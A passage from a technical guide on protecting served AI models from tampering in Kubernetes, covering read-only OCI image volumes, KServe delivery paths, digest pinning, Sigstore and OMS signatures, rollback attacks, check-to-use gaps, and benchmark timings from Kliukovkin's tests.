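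A delete request that tests a lock must include the file's version ID. Without it, S3 only adds a delete marker and returns a success code, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the lock had failed. The tester can use a dummy file with a one-day lock in governance mode, and should try to delete it once with the publisher's credential and once with an administrator's.

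## Delivering models as read-only container images

A server that reads its model from a bucket downloads the files every time it starts, and it holds a credential for the bucket while it runs. Kubernetes delivers the server's own software as a container image, which the machine downloads and keeps a copy of without involving the program inside. A company can package its models as images and deliver them the same way.

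### Layers, manifests and digests

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the standard format for container images. An image consists of file archives called layers, a small configuration file, and a manifest that lists the other parts. A server called a registry stores the images. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for mounting images as volumes, uses the term "OCI artifact" for other content in the OCI format, including models.

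The manifest contains the digest of every layer and has its own digest. If someone changes one byte of the weights, both the layer's digest and the manifest's digest change. A single reference such as `registry.internal/contracts@sha256:7728…` therefore identifies every file in a release. However, anyone with permission to push images to that part of the registry can usually move a tag such as `contracts:8` to a different manifest.

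The publishing job could build the contract-review server's image from these instructions:

```dockerfile
FROM scratch
COPY base-7/ /models/base/
COPY contracts-8/ /models/contracts/
```

Each `COPY` line creates a layer. When the company releases a new adapter, only the second layer changes, so a machine that already has the first doesn't download the base weights again. This works only if the new build reproduces the first layer exactly. If two layers contain a file with the same path, the file in the later layer replaces the one in the earlier layer, so a reviewer should inspect the combined files.

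Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* describes a specialised packaging tool that generates a build file from a model's directory. CNCF's *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases* (2025) points out that companies can sign and scan packaged models with the tools they already use for container images. A vulnerability scanner may find outdated software in an image, but it won't find a backdoor in the model's weights.

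### From the publishing job to the server

An image volume is a Kubernetes volume whose contents come from an OCI image. Several programs handle the model before the server reads it:

1. The publishing job builds the image and pushes it to the registry, using a credential that only this job holds.
2. An operator writes the image's digest into the pod's specification.
3. Kubernetes checks the specification and assigns the pod to a machine.
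4. The kubelet, Kubernetes' agent on that machine, asks the container runtime to pull the image. The runtime is the program that fetches images and starts containers, and containerd is a common one.
5. The runtime downloads any layers it doesn't have, checks their digests and unpacks them into one directory.
6. The runtime mounts the directory in the server's container, and the server loads the model.

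The relevant part of the specification is short:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
    - name: server
      volumeMounts:
        - {name: models, mountPath: /models, subPath: models}
  volumes:
    - name: models
      image:
        reference: registry.internal/contracts@sha256:7728…  # full digest
        pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

The server needs no write access because it takes part only in the last step. It doesn't need a registry credential either, since the kubelet supplies the one used to pull the image. This avoids the problem of containers in one pod sharing a bucket role.

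Image volumes are always read-only, so an engineer can't make the model writable by forgetting `readOnly`. Kubernetes would need a further design change to support writable ones. The kubelet also keeps an image on the machine while any pod there refers to it, so that machine's own clean-up won't remove an image that running services use.

Whether a company can use image volumes depends on its Kubernetes version:

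| Kubernetes version | State of image volumes |
|---|---|
| 1.31 and 1.32 | Alpha, off by default, no `subPath` |
| 1.33 and 1.34 | Beta, off by default, `subPath` available |
| 1.35 | Beta, on by default |
| 1.36 | Stable, on by default |

Kubernetes (2024) introduced image volumes in August 2024, and AI models were one of the main reasons. The design document dates the beta to version 1.34, but Kubernetes (2025) announced it with 1.33. Image volumes also require a recent container runtime. According to Kliukovkin, the containerd runtime supports them from version 2.1 and `subPath` from 2.2. The CRI-O runtime supports image volumes from 1.31.

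### KServe's four delivery paths

KServe has four ways to deliver a model, one of which was awaiting approval in July 2026. Kliukovkin compares them by what fetches the files and whether a check at pod admission, when Kubernetes accepts or rejects a new pod, can link the model reference to the bytes delivered.

| Path and address | Who fetches the files | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can an admission check bind them? | Status in July 2026 |
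|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sidecar, `oci://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, with a digest | Stable |
| Image volume, `oci+native://` | Container runtime, for the kubelet | Yes | Yes, with a digest | Merged |
| OCI download, `oci+fetch://` | Storage initializer | No | No | Under review |
| Object storage, such as `s3://` | Storage initializer | No | No | Established |

The model sidecar, the older of the two paths that use the container runtime, is an extra container that KServe runs from the model image in the server's pod. According to KServe's *Serving models with OCI images*, the sidecar creates a symbolic link to its own files through `/proc`, the directory where Linux exposes information about running processes, and the server follows that link to read the model. KServe (2024) made the sidecar a stable feature in version 0.14, and Red Hat's *Storing models* offers it as an alternative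 to a bucket.

The link is not a read-only mount, so file permissions have to protect the model. KServe's sample image gives its group write permission on the model directory, and the sample output suggests that the sidecar runs in that group. If the server also runs in that group, an attacker who controls it could probably replace the model file. This would not affect other pods, because each container writes to its own layer on top of the shared image, but the replacement file could remain after the server's container restarts. Removing the group's write permission from the image would prevent the replacement, unless the server runs as root.

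A sidecar also runs programs from the model image, such as `ln` and `sleep`. An image volume only supplies files, so nothing in it runs unless the server loads it as code.

For the `oci+native://` path, KServe writes the image reference into the pod's specification as an image volume and leaves out the sidecar and the storage initializer. KServe's maintainers had merged this path by July 2026. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) does not list it among that release's features, so an operator should check that the installed version supports it.

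The `oci+fetch://` path is for clusters without image volumes. The storage initializer downloads the image from the registry and extracts the model. This path works with any Kubernetes version, but as with object storage, the download is repeated for every new pod.

A cluster-wide setting controls which OCI path KServe uses for a plain `oci://` address. If an administrator changed that setting to the download path, services using that address would lose the node's copy and the admission check. Writing `oci+native://` in each service's configuration avoids this.

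### What an admission check can confirm

An admission check runs before the machine fetches the model, so it can inspect only the pod's specification. With an image volume, it can confirm that the digest in the specification is on the company's approved list. The runtime then rejects any download that doesn't match the digest.

With a bucket address, the check can't establish what the server will load, even if it looks up the file's current contents, because someone might replace the file before the storage initializer downloads it. The `oci+fetch://` path has a similar weakness even though it uses an OCI image. The image reference appears only as an argument to the initializer, and KServe's own code fetches the files after the check has finished.

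Existing checks may also overlook image volumes. The Kubernetes project warned that policies that check a pod's images would need updating to check its volumes for images too. Kliukovkin found that two common tools, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, still needed custom configuration to do this. Red Hat's *Add RHACS Support for Detecting and Scanning OCI Image Volumes (OpenShift 4.20)*, a feature request for its cluster security product, reports that the product displayed such volumes as "unknown". A company's rule that containers may use only images from `registry.internal` might therefore not cover model volumes.

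### How long each path takes

Kliukovkin measured three of the paths, leaving out `oci+fetch://` because KServe had not merged it. His cluster was one rented server with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second, and the registry and object store ran on the same machine. He padded a tiny working model with random data to make artefacts of 2, 14 and 140 GB, then timed how long a new pod took to return its first prediction.

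He ran each combination ten times, or five times at 140 GB. The table gives the medians in seconds. In a first start, the machine has no copy of the image, and in a warm start it already has one.

| Path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First | 38.6 | 443.4 | 4,585.5 |
| Image volume | Warm | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Model sidecar | First | 59.6 | 363.3 | 4,603.0 |
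| Model sidecar | Warm | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Object storage | First | 39.6 | 137.8 | 2,318.8 |
| Object storage | Repeated download | 30.0 | 128.4 | 2,441.6 |

A warm start with an image volume takes about the same time at every model size because the machine doesn't copy the model. The sidecar adds about four seconds because Kubernetes has to start another container. The object-storage path keeps nothing on the machine, so at 140 GB a new replica waits about 41 minutes, 208 times as long as with an image volume.

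That ratio mainly shows the benefit of keeping a local copy. KServe has an optional cache that copies models from buckets to selected machines, but Kliukovkin left it out of the comparison. An operator with that cache could avoid most repeated downloads without packaging models as images.

The first start takes about twice as long with an image because containerd writes the downloaded layer to disk and then unpacks it into a second location, while the storage initializer writes the files only once. At 125 MiB per second, reading or writing 140 GB takes roughly 18 minutes, so the measured times of 39 and 76 minutes are close to two and four passes over the disk. This fits a setup in which the source files were on the same disk. A download would then read and write the files once, and an image pull would also have to read the layer back and write the unpacked files.

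With a registry on another machine, the source reads would no longer compete for the local disk. If that disk were still the bottleneck, the first pull could take up to three times as long as a plain download. If the network were the bottleneck, the difference could be much smaller. The factor of two from this setup may therefore not hold elsewhere.

Even so, two successive starts on the same machine at 140 GB take less time in total with an image volume (about 4,597 seconds) than with object storage (about 4,760 seconds). If an autoscaler adds a new machine for each replica, every start is the first on its machine, so the plain download is faster. An administrator can reduce the wait by pulling the image before the machine receives any pods, for example with the `crictl pull` command in Alauda's *Using KServe Modelcar for Model Storage*.

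Like HyperPod's node cache, image volumes need one copy of the model per machine. But different services can share that copy. If the chat server's image had the same base layer, it could use the copy already on each machine.

The experiment doesn't show how soon a 70-billion-parameter model would answer a question. It used a tiny model that needed no GPU. A real server would still have to load 140 GB of weights after the volume was ready, and reading them from this disk would add about 18 minutes to the 11.7 seconds. The test also ran over a local network, so its time excludes delays from a distant or overloaded registry.

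Kliukovkin wrote the code for both `oci+native://` and `oci+fetch://`, so he had an interest in a favourable result. He discloses this and has published the test programs and raw data so others can repeat the measurements. He also reports the slow first start, which counts against his design. The object-storage results varied most at 140 GB, probably because the storage initializer sometimes ran out of memory and restarted. He had to raise its memory limit fourfold, and others who download models of this size through KServe may need to do the same.

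### Who can still change the model

Packaging a model as an image takes write access away from the server, but several other identities can still affect what it loads:

| Identity | If pods use a tag | If pods use a digest |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can push to the registry | Can move the tag to another image | Can add images, but no pod uses them until someone edits its specification |
| Anyone who can delete from the registry | Can prevent new machines from loading the model | The same |
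| Anyone who can edit the pod's specification | Can choose another image | The same, unless an admission check stops them |
| Anyone with root access to the machine | Can alter the local copy | The same |

If servers refer to a model by tag, everyone who can push to its repository belongs in *W(a)*. Referring to the model by digest removes them from that set, so a company can let trainers push candidates to the registry without letting them change models in service. The publishing job should still be the only one that can push to the production repository, because a careless operator might copy the wrong digest from that repository.

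Moving a tag can also leave replicas with different models. With the pull policy `IfNotPresent`, a machine that already has an image under the tag `8` keeps using it, while a new machine fetches the image the tag now points to. KServe recommends a specific tag instead of `latest` so that machines can reuse their local copies and start faster, but someone can still move a specific tag.

Someone who can edit the specification could also leave the digest unchanged and change the server's launch command to load a model from elsewhere. The admission check therefore has to cover the command and its arguments as well as the image reference.

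The runtime verifies the layers when it downloads them but usually doesn't check the unpacked files before each mount. An attacker with root access to the machine could edit those files, and every later warm start there would use the altered model. Restarting the pod would not fix this, even with the pull policy `Always`, because the runtime normally reuses a local image if its recorded digest matches. After a break-in, the company should replace the machine or at least delete its stored images. Pods also should not have writable `hostPath` mounts that expose the runtime's storage directory.

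A malicious image could also attack the runtime. The Kubernetes project considers path traversal, the kind of flaw found in Triton's load call, a high risk here too. The runtime usually has root access, so machines should pull model images only from registries the company trusts.

### Testing image delivery

The tester can put the three dummy files from the earlier write test in a small image and mount that image in a copy of the serving pod. All four write attempts should fail with "Read-only file system", although a sidecar may give "Permission denied" instead.

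The tester should then try to create one pod whose image volume comes from an unapproved registry and another whose image volume refers to an approved image by tag. The cluster should reject both. If it accepts either, the admission check probably covers only the containers' own images.

To test the registry's permissions, the tester can try to push a dummy image to the production repository from the serving container and then from a trainer's account. The registry should refuse both pushes. The tester should also search the serving container for registry credentials, since someone may have mounted the pull secret there even though the server doesn't need it.

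## Checking digests and signatures before a model is loaded

If the contract-review server gets its model as a container image, the machine's runtime compares each download with the digest in the pod's specification. A server that reads files from `/models` or a bucket normally loads whatever it finds under the right name, without checking a digest. So if an engineer gives the notebook server a temporary writable mount and forgets to remove it, an altered model can go into service despite the earlier precautions.

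Checking the files before loading them adds a second barrier. It can prevent the server from using a changed file, though it doesn't prevent anyone from making the change. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, advises checking a model each time someone uses it, including at deployment.

### A manifest for the contract adapter

Suppose version 8 of the contract adapter consists of three files. The publishing job calculates a SHA-256 digest for each one and writes a manifest (the digests here are invented and shortened):

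```
4be1…  adapter_config.json
c07a…  adapter_model.safetensors
92d5…  chat_template.jinja
```

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same number. The job then calculates the digest of the manifest itself, say `e63f…`, which identifies the whole release, as an image manifest's digest identifies an image. The job must list the files in a fixed order, because otherwise the same files could produce different manifests.

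A program checks the release by building a new manifest from the files it finds and comparing it with the approved one. It must also reject files that the approved manifest doesn't list. The command `sha256sum --check` reads only the listed files, so it would miss an added pickle file that a loader might use.

Signing one manifest for the whole release also prevents anyone from mixing files from different releases. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine correctly signed files that were never meant to work together. For example, half the shards of version 7 combined with half of version 8 would pass a check of each file's signature.

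### Where the server gets the expected digest

If the manifest is in `/models/adapters/contracts/8/`, beside the files it describes, an attacker who can write there can replace the adapter, calculate the new digests and overwrite the manifest, and the server's check will pass. A manifest stored there still detects interrupted copies and disk errors, but it gives little protection against deliberate changes.

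The company can instead use digest pinning, which means putting `e63f…` in the server's deployment specification, which nobody can edit through the model store. The attacker can still replace both the adapter and the manifest, but the result won't match the pinned digest. However, somebody has to edit the specification for every release.

A signed manifest can be stored beside the model. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that no one else holds, and servers check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can write a new manifest but can't produce a valid signature for it.

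### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS, OpenSSF's standard format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory, including the configuration and tokenizer, and makes one signature that covers all the hashes. It saves the result in a separate file, such as `model.sig`, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model.

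The signature file has three layers:

1. The innermost is a statement that names the files and gives their digests, in a format from the in-toto project.
2. An envelope holds the statement together with the signature over it.
3. A bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

Two sources describe the innermost layer differently. According to securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for Red Hat's version of the signing tool, the files are the statement's "subjects", the items its claims are about. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a tutorial on the same software, instead describes a separate list of files and one digest for the whole model. The signature covers the list of files in both cases, but a company that wants to check a model's name or version needs to know where its tool records them, which it can find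 out by decoding a signature file.

### How a server knows who signed

The simplest method uses a long-lived key. The company generates a key pair, gives the private key to the publishing job and puts the public key in each server's configuration. If the private key stays in a hardware device that signs on request, an attacker who takes over the job can't copy the key, but can still sign with it while they control the job.

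Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets a publisher sign a model without a long-lived key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that an automated job can use its own identity in the same way. Sigstore records each signing event in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. If an attacker signs a model with the publisher's identity, the publisher can find out from the log, but only if somebody watches it. A company that doesn't want to publish its signing events can run a private Sigstore instance or use ordinary keys.

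The server's check then has four steps:

1. Confirm that the signer is the one its configuration names. With Sigstore, this means checking the certificate, the identity, the login provider and the log entry.
2. Confirm that the signature matches the statement.
3. Calculate the digests of the files on disk.
4. Compare them with the signed list.

The first step is easy to get wrong because the bundle can contain the key used to verify it. An attacker can sign an altered model with their own key and put that key in the bundle, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The server must therefore take the permitted key or identity from its own settings. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of Granite models to check for the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com`. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

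Red Hat tested the fourth step by signing a Granite model and then deleting its `config.json`. The tool reported "Signature mismatch" and rejected the model. An operator could accidentally weaken this step by using an option, listed in Sigstore's *Releases*, that ignores files not on the signed list. The tool also skips Git's own files by default, so a server should not load anything from them.

A signature shows who approved a set of files, but Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves the organisation that uses the model to decide which signers to trust. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, so the publishing job can check NVIDIA's signature when it downloads one. If the job then converts the weights to another format, the signature no longer matches, and the company has to sign the converted files itself.

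### Old releases with valid signatures

The company has withdrawn version 6 of the contract adapter, but the publisher's signature on it is still valid. An attacker who can write to the store could copy the old files and their signature into the directory for version 8. A server that checks only who signed the files would accept them. Kliukovkin calls this a rollback attack and notes that the attacker could also substitute a different model from the same signer.

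To prevent both, the server has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer. The name and version must be inside the signed statement, since an attacker could edit a version number in an unsigned file or directory name. The server must get the expected values from trusted configuration.

| What happens | Digest beside the model | Digest in trusted configuration | Signature, checking signer only | Signature, also checking name and version |
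|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy stops halfway | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An attacker replaces the files and any metadata beside them | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An attacker restores an older signed release | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| An attacker substitutes another model from the same signer | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| An attacker signs an altered model with the publisher's key | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
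| The publisher approves a model with a backdoor | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Pinning detects the most, and for a service with one model that changes monthly, updating the digest takes little work. Signatures suit a company with hundreds of adapters, because a server can accept a new one without a new digest in its settings. The company could set a minimum version for each adapter, such as version 7, so that servers reject version 6. But a server with that rule can't detect that version 8 exists, so an attacker could keep it on version 7 indefinitely. Kliukovkin lists freshness, the problem of proving that a release is recent enough, as an open question in his design.

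Someone who can edit the server's settings can defeat either method by replacing the pinned digest, adding their own key to the permitted signers or turning the check off.

### KServe's proposed check

The check has to run where a program has access to the files that the server will load. For models in buckets, Kliukovkin has proposed putting it in KServe's storage initializer, which downloads the model before the server starts. The proposal, RFC 5789, would let an operator specify an expected digest, a permitted signer or both. The initializer would check the downloaded model and pass it to the server only if the check succeeded.

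In the proposal's "enforce" mode, the initializer refuses to start the server after any error, including a wrong digest, a missing signature, an unreachable source of trusted keys or a crashed verifier. If the initializer accepted unsigned models, an attacker who can write to the bucket could bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

In "warn" mode, the server starts even if the check fails, and KServe reports the failure. Kliukovkin intends this for a limited period while a company signs its existing models, and says the mode doesn't guarantee integrity. Administrators could set the mode for each namespace, but changing it would require cluster-wide rights, so a team couldn't turn off its own check.

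In July 2026, KServe's maintainers were still reviewing the proposal and had not merged it. The features that Spolti listed in April for KServe 0.18 don't include model verification. The proposed design leaves out models that arrive as image volumes or sidecars because a check at pod admission can cover them.

An operator who wants automatic checks sooner can try a separate add-on, which Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes as an early, alpha-stage version. It adds an init container that checks a model on a mounted volume, and the pod doesn't start if the check fails. It has three limits that matter here:

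- It checks only pods that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them. Someone who leaves out the label skips the check, so the company needs a cluster rule that requires it.
- It supports only one verification policy per namespace. The chat and contract-review servers load different files, so they might need separate namespaces.
- It has no digest-pinning mode, according to Kliukovkin, so a rollback to an older signed release could pass.

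### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Calculating a digest means reading every byte. Kliukovkin measured how much this adds to a download on the same rented server that he used for his start-up tests:

| Model size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash in a separate pass afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s (under 0.1% difference) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

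Hashing files during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. A separate pass after the download has to read the files again. At 14 GB, the files still fit in the server's 32 GB of memory, so the second pass took only 13 seconds. At 140 GB, the server had to read them from its slow disk, which took almost 20 minutes.

The disk caused most of that delay, so a faster disk would reduce it. But a faster connection could increase the delay from hashing during the download. The 13-second pass implies a hashing speed of about 1 GB per second, so hashing would slow any download faster than that unless the program hashed several files at once. The measurements also exclude checking the signature, which takes about the same time for any model size but may require contacting Sigstore over the network.

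A server that reads `/models` from a shared file system doesn't download the files, so it has to hash them in a separate step. In the earlier example of six replicas that start together, this could add another 14 minutes to the 14 they already need to read the model. A 35 MB adapter takes only a few hundredths of a second to hash, so the company can check adapters, templates and configuration files at every start, even if it checks the base weights less often.

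### Changes between the check and the load

Suppose an init container checks the 140 GB of weights in `/models` from 10:00 to 10:18, and the server then starts to load them. If someone replaces a shard at 10:20, before the server has read it, the server loads a file that nobody has checked. This check-to-use gap exists whenever one program checks a file and another opens it later while a third can still write to it.

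Restarts can lengthen the time between checking a model and loading it. If a server crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts only its container and doesn't run the init containers again, so the new process loads files that may have been checked weeks ago. If the server has a writable mount, contrary to the earlier advice, an attacker who controls the server could edit the weights, crash the process and have the altered weights loaded without another check.

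KServe's proposal only partly closes the gap. The server gets the checked files through a read-only mount, but another container in the pod might be able to write to the same volume. Kliukovkin assumes that the machine, every container in the pod, and anyone who can run commands inside the pod are trustworthy.

The init container checks the copy on its pod's private volume before the server mounts the volume read-only. If no other container mounts the volume, only people with root access to the machine or the power to change the pod can alter the files between the check and the load. Restarts are also safe, because the files can't have changed since the check. Each replica needs 140 GB of disk space for its copy. A shared store saves that space, but the company still has to trust every identity that can write to the store between the check and the load.

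**Repeated checking.** The server's launch command can check the files before it starts the server, so a restarted container checks them again. This leaves only the time between the check and the load for a file to change undetected. Alternatively, a sidecar can recheck the files while the server runs, as a prototype mode of Sigstore's add-on does. On Kliukovkin's disk, each pass over 140 GB would take at least 18 minutes. An attacker could change a file, wait for a server to load it and restore the original before the next pass reached that file.

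**File-system verification.** The Linux feature fs-verity makes the kernel check a file's data as programs read it. When the publishing job turns it on for a file, the kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups and repeats this until one hash remains. The resulting structure, a Merkle tree, lets the kernel check one block without reading the whole file. Programs can't write to the file after that, and if someone alters the data on the disk directly, a program that reads the altered block gets an error. Even a server that runs a model straight from a memory-mapped file gets this protection for each block it reads from disk.

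The fs-verity hash tree for a 140 GB model is about 1.1 GB. The kernel can return the file's fs-verity digest without reading the file again, which makes checks after a restart almost instant. That digest differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file, so the company has to record it separately.

fs-verity doesn't stop anyone from deleting a file or renaming another one in its place, and the replacement could have its own valid tree. The server therefore has to compare the digest of the file it has actually opened with a trusted value. The feature also depends on the file system. It works on common local ones such as ext4, so it could protect a cache on each machine, but a server that mounts `/models` over NFS can't use it to check what the file server sends.

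**Checking in GPU memory.** *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check to the last point before use. Its program loads the weights into GPU memory and hashes them there. Thousands of threads each hash a block of 8,192 bytes, and the program combines the results in a Merkle tree. Any change to the file before loading therefore changes the digest.

The largest model in the Sentry tests, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing it on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. The fastest version of Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as the processor with SHA-3, but at most about 52 times as fast with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Sentry needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, about 0.6% of the model's size. A simpler version that first copied the weights into one block needed as much extra memory as the model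 itself. Signing the digest took 8.94 milliseconds.

Gan and Ghodsi don't report how much the check lengthens a model's total loading time, so their speed-ups can't be compared directly with Kliukovkin's percentages. A 140 GB model is about 16 times as large as GPT2-XL and would usually have to be split across several processors, a setup they didn't test. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA hardware.

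Sentry's model check covers only the weights. Chat templates and tokenizers never reach the GPU, so the server still needs an ordinary check for those files. If the weights are in a pickle file, any code in it runs during loading, before Sentry has anything to hash, so Sentry is most useful with safetensors.

| Method | Does it close the gap? | After a container restart | Main cost for a 140 GB model |
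|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only handover | Yes, except for people who control the machine or pod | The protected files are still there | 140 GB of disk per replica |
| Check in the launch command | No, but it shortens the gap | Checks again | Another full read at each start |
| fs-verity | Yes, if the server checks the file it has opened | Checks each block as the kernel reads it from disk | About 1.1 GB of disk, local file systems only |
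| Sentry | Yes, for weights | Checks again as the weights load | Unmeasured at this size |

For the contract-review server, a read-only handover is the simplest choice if the machines have enough disk space. The files can be hashed while the init container copies them, so hashing adds little time. None of the four methods covers a model that is loaded later through a management call. For example, vLLM's `/update_weights` replaces weights that have already passed every check.

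### Testing that the server refuses a bad model

The tester can use a copy of the serving pod with a small dummy model and try each of these changes in turn:

- Change one byte of the weights.
- Add a file that the manifest doesn't list.
- Delete the signature.
- Substitute an older release together with its valid signature.
- Sign the model with the tester's own account.
- Block the verifier's network access, if it needs any.

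The server should refuse to start in every case. If it accepts only the older release, the check probably covers the signer but not the version. To test restarts, the tester starts the server with a good model, alters a file from the publisher's side and crashes the server process. The restarted server should either refuse the altered file or still have the protected original.

### Can an attacker use the check to stop the service?

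If a server refuses every model that fails verification, an attacker can easily cause an outage, because changing one byte in the store stops new replicas from starting. Kliukovkin acknowledges this and considers it the right trade-off.

The check gives an attacker with write access little new power, because they could already cause the same outage by deleting the model. Replicas that are already running keep answering, so the company has some time to restore the files. The check prevents the attacker from quietly changing the answers, a change that would be worse for the lawyers than an outage.

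Refusing to load unverified models creates new ways for the service to fail, even without any access to the store. If a server has to contact Sigstore when it starts, an attacker or an ordinary network fault can stop new replicas from starting by blocking that connection. An expired certificate could stop all new replicas at once. The company can avoid most of these failures by pinning digests or keeping the public key on each machine, since neither requires a network connection.

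The company can also keep a second approved release in storage that the publishing job's everyday credential can't change. If version 8 fails its check, an administrator can switch the servers to version 7 and its pinned digest. An automatic switch would shorten the outage but would also let an attacker force the older version into service by damaging the newer one. The fallback must therefore be a release the company would still be willing to run, which rules out version 6.
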